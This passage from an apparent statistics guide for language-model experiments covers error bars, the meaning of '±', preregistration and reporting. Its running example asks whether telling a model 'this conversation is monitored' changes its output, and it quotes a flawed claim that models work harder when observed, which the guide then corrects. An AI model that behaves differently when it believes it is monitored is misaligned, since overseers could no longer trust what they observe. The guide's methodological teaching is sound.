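Large degrees of freedom are a warning sign when the claim is about prompts in general. They can also be correct, as in the larger experiment's fixed-prompt test, which has 360.

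Small degrees of freedom do not guarantee that the unit is right. The paired tests in the study of advice on quitting smoking have 47 degrees of freedom, although the study used only four questions. Rank tests and tests based on the normal distribution have no degrees of freedom to check, so researchers who use them should state the number of units instead.

### What "±" can mean

In the six-prompt experiment, the average monitored rating was 6.5. A paper might report this as "6.5 ± 0.43" or "6.5 ± 2.63", and both could be correct calculations from the same 30 ratings:

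| What follows the "±" | Value |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of all 30 ratings | 2.37 |
| Standard deviation of ratings of the same prompt | 0.50 |
| Standard error if all 30 ratings were independent | 0.43 |
| Standard error for similar prompts | 1.02 |
| Standard error for these six prompts | 0.09 |
| Half-width of the 95% confidence interval for similar prompts | 2.63 |
| Half-width of the 95% confidence interval for these six prompts | 0.19 |

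The largest value is 29 times the smallest. Readers can't tell from an unlabeled "±" whether it describes the spread of the scores or the uncertainty of the average, or whether that uncertainty covers other prompts.

The same applies to error bars on a chart. A useful label would be "95% confidence interval for the mean over similar prompts, based on six prompt averages".

Even well-labeled error bars can mislead readers in a crossed design. For similar prompts, the 95% interval is 3.0 to 8.4 for the unmonitored average and 3.9 to 9.1 for the monitored one. The interval for the difference is much narrower, 0.40 to 1.26, because the large differences between prompts cancel out. Readers who see only the first two intervals, which overlap almost completely, might conclude that monitoring made no difference. A chart of the six differences, with one confidence interval for their mean, would show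 the result much better.

### Deciding the analysis in advance

A researcher who can generate hundreds of responses in minutes can try several wordings, models and tests and then report only what worked. Preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data, makes this harder to do unnoticed. Lin recommends that the plan include the prompts, model settings, main comparisons, analysis, stopping rule and limits of the claims the study will make. Because researchers usually have to adjust their prompts first, Lin suggests registering one plan for developing and testing the prompts and scoring method, and a second for the final experiment. If researchers later find a better analysis, they should report it alongside the original one and explain the change.

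The plan should separate the main comparisons from exploratory ones. Lin recommends a correction such as Holm's for the main comparisons. For a limited set of exploratory tests, researchers can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of significant results that are false. If the exploration is open-ended, Lin recommends giving confidence intervals without claiming significance. Suh and colleagues found that only 15 of 82 radiology studies comparing three or more readers (people or models) adjusted their p-values for multiple comparisons. Researchers should also disclose the prompt versions they tried and abandoned.

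A stopping rule has to match the question too. Lin gives the example of repeating a questionnaire until the 95% confidence interval extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the mean score. For a claim about similar prompts, the researcher must calculate that interval from the variation between prompts.

Preregistration is weaker evidence for language model experiments than for clinical trials, because a researcher could run the whole experiment in an afternoon and register the plan the next day. Timestamps on the raw outputs help, but they can't rule out earlier runs that the researcher didn't share. A second experiment with new prompts, ideally by another team, would be more convincing and is often cheap.

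The checklists for behavioral science and medicine include little about preregistration. Feuerriegel and colleagues preregistered the study that produced their checklist, but the checklist has no item on preregistration. Gallifant and colleagues ask for registration details only when researchers evaluate a model in a healthcare setting, although they ask researchers in all studies to report performance on metrics chosen in advance.

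### A results paragraph and its correction

A poor report of the six-prompt experiment might read:

> Quality was significantly higher under monitoring (6.5 ± 2.4) than without it (5.7 ± 2.4; n = 60, p < 0.001). Language models therefore work harder when they know they are being observed.

The paragraph doesn't name the test or mention that there were only six prompts, and "n = 60" makes it look as if there were 60 independent observations. If the "±" values are standard deviations and each condition has 30 ratings, a pooled Welch's test would give a p-value of about 0.2, so the reported value must come from a different analysis. It could be the fixed-prompt test or a mixed model without a random slope, but neither would support a claim about prompts in general, let alone about all language models. The ratings also can't show that a model "works harder" or "knows" anything.

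A better version, with invented names and dates for the models, would be:

> We tested whether adding "this conversation is monitored" to the system prompt changes the average quality rating on requests similar to our six prompts. We generated five responses to each prompt under each condition with ExampleModel-2026-03-03 on March 10, 2026, at temperature 1.0, in random order and in separate conversations. ExampleJudge-2026-01-15 rated each response from 0 to 10 without seeing the system prompt. All 60 ratings were valid, and we excluded none. We averaged the ratings for each prompt under each condition and used the prompt as the unit of analysis. The average rating was 0.83 points higher with the monitoring sentence (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.26; paired t-test, t(5) = 5.00, p = 0.004). An exact sign-flip test, which doesn't assume normally distributed differences, gave p = 0.03.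 The estimated variances were 6.4 between prompts, 0.03 for prompt-by-condition effects and 0.25 within prompts. We registered this one comparison and both tests before generating any responses. We used one model and one wording of the monitoring sentence, so the result may not apply to others. The supplement contains every response and rating, labeled by prompt and condition.

Six prompts are too few to estimate the prompt-by-condition variance well. The data are compatible with any value from zero to about 0.45, so a researcher planning a larger study shouldn't rely on the estimate of 0.03.

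In a short paper, the model details can go in the methods section and the variances in an appendix. The number of prompts, the unit of analysis and the confidence interval should stay next to the p-value, because readers need them to interpret it.
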